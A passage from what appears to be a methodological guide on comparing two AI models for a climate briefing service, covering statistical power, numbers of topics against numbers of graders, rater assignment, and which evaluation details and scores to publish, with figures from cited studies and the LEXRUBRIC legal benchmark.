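| 0.10 | 32 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 126 | 251 |
| 0.03 | 349 | 697 |

Using the same topics halves the number of briefings needed, with no downside. Detecting a difference half as large, however, takes four times as many topics. With 20 topics, the service could reliably detect only differences of about 0.125 or more, which is five points on a 40-point rubric like the one for the AMOC.

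With the 60 topics in the plan, the service can reliably detect a difference of 0.07, but it wanted to detect 0.05. If B really is better by 0.05, the specialists' grades alone have about an even chance of showing it. Adding the judge's grades could raise that to about two in three, if they help as much with the difference between models as they did with A's average. The service should know this before it starts, so that it can find more specialist hours or decide to buy the cheaper model if the result is too close to call.

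Large tests have the same difficulty separating models with close scores. On the 649 questions of LEXRUBRIC, the Chinese legal test by Chen and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 scored 75.21% and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored 75.12%. The difference is 0.09 points, with a 95% interval from −1.06 to 1.25. That width implies that the per-question gap between the models had a standard deviation of about 15 points (0.15), so the 0.20 assumed above is only slightly pessimistic. Confirming a true difference of 0.09 points would take more than 200,000 questions, and a difference that small should not matter to any buyer.

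These formulas assume that the topics are independent. Ten briefings on different aspects of the AMOC would rely on many of the same papers, so a model that misread one paper might make errors in several briefings. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The service should spread its topics widely, or at least group related topics when calculating the standard error.

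### More topics or more graders

With a fixed number of specialist readings, it is usually better to cover more topics than to have two people read the same briefing. Let T be the variance, across topics, of the true difference between the models, and G the variance that a grader's error adds. If k specialists each read both briefings on n topics, the variance of the average difference is

(T + G/k) / n.

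Adding topics reduces the error from both T and G, while adding graders per topic reduces only the error from G. If T and G are both 0.02, sixty topics with one grader each give a standard error of 0.026. Thirty topics with two graders each also require sixty readings, but give a standard error of 0.032.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by professional translators to simulate many small evaluations and check whether a repeat would confirm the significant differences between systems. For a fixed budget, one rating per item gave the most stable rankings, because it spread the ratings over more items. When two raters ranked the English-to-Chinese systems on a single document, their rankings correlated at only 0.29 on average (Kendall's tau), compared with 0.85 over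 all the documents they shared.

Riley and colleagues also recommend that the same person rate every system's version of a text, so that a harsh rater is harsh to all of them, and that raters share the work equally. For the climate service, one specialist should read A's and B's briefings on a topic, in random order, and several specialists should divide the topics equally. If a single oceanographer read everything, the result would depend on that person's taste, no matter how many topics were covered.

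However, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using a fixed budget for as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible than covering more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's habits raised the best number of raters for a set of toxicity ratings from nine to 20. The simple formula above applies to averages with independent errors. It fails when raters have persistent habits or when the evaluator also wants to measure the spread of opinion. People probably differ more about what is toxic than specialists do about whether a briefing misreports a paper.

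New topics also take specialist time to prepare. If preparing a topic takes four hours and reading its two briefings takes each reader one hour, 120 hours will cover 24 topics with one reader or 20 topics with two. When T and G are equal, using two readers gives a slightly lower standard error, 0.039 against 0.041. A second reader can therefore be worth having when every topic needs a detailed rubric or reference.

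A second or third reader matters most when the decision concerns one briefing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) analysed ratings of how appropriate second-language learners' responses were, and found a reliability of 0.69 for a single rater's score and 0.87 for the average of three raters. The service should therefore have two or three specialists read each high-stakes briefing. It also needs a second reader on perhaps ten of the random topics to measure how closely its specialists agree.

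### What to publish

Another agency should be able to tell from the published results whether they apply to its own briefings. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's industry department, recommends openness by default. For the climate service, that means publishing

- the decision the evaluation was for, and the rules for stopping that the service set in advance;
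- the versions of both models, their settings and search tools, and the full prompts;
- the judge's version and its complete prompt, including any examples;
- the rubric, with its weights and any later changes;
- the number of specialists, their fields and training, and what they knew about each briefing's origin;
- how the service chose the topics and the sample for review;
- agreement between specialists, and between the judge and specialists, for each type of criterion;
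- raw and corrected scores, with intervals;
- scores for each quality, and every disqualifying fault;
- any connection between the evaluators and the models' developers.

The judge's examples belong on the list because they can change the result. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers the same and varied only how many of the judge's examples ended in "yes". With mostly "yes" examples, measured accuracy on one test rose by 26.8 points, but the judge's agreement with people did not improve. Mostly "no" examples had no comparable effect. Someone could therefore choose examples that inflate a model's score, and a reader who saw only the score could not tell.

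An interval needs a statement of what it covers. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions, and the two need different estimates of uncertainty. The service cares about briefings it hasn't commissioned yet, so its interval has to allow for the choice of topics. If the service reports results from a panel of model judges, it should also state whether they describe only how those particular models judged or estimate what any capable judge would conclude.

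Scores on individual qualities can matter more than the total. On LEXRUBRIC, Kimi K2.6 ranked first overall but scored 42.55% on ethics and safety, which includes avoiding misleading or overconfident advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked sixth overall but had the highest score on that dimension, 72.74%. A buyer who worries most about overconfident advice might reasonably choose Claude Sonnet 4.6.

To limit leakage, the service should hold back some topics and their rubrics. It can describe how it chose them, publish a few examples, and let an independent auditor see the rest.

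The service should also save every briefing along with the specialists' marks. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on executives' decisions, warns that a new group of experts would produce different numbers, and that newer models are harder to add once the original experts are unavailable. When model C comes out next year, the new reviewers can mark some of A's and B's old briefings alongside C's, without knowing which are which. If they give the old briefings higher marks than the original specialists did, they are more generous markers, and the service shouldn't credit C with the difference.
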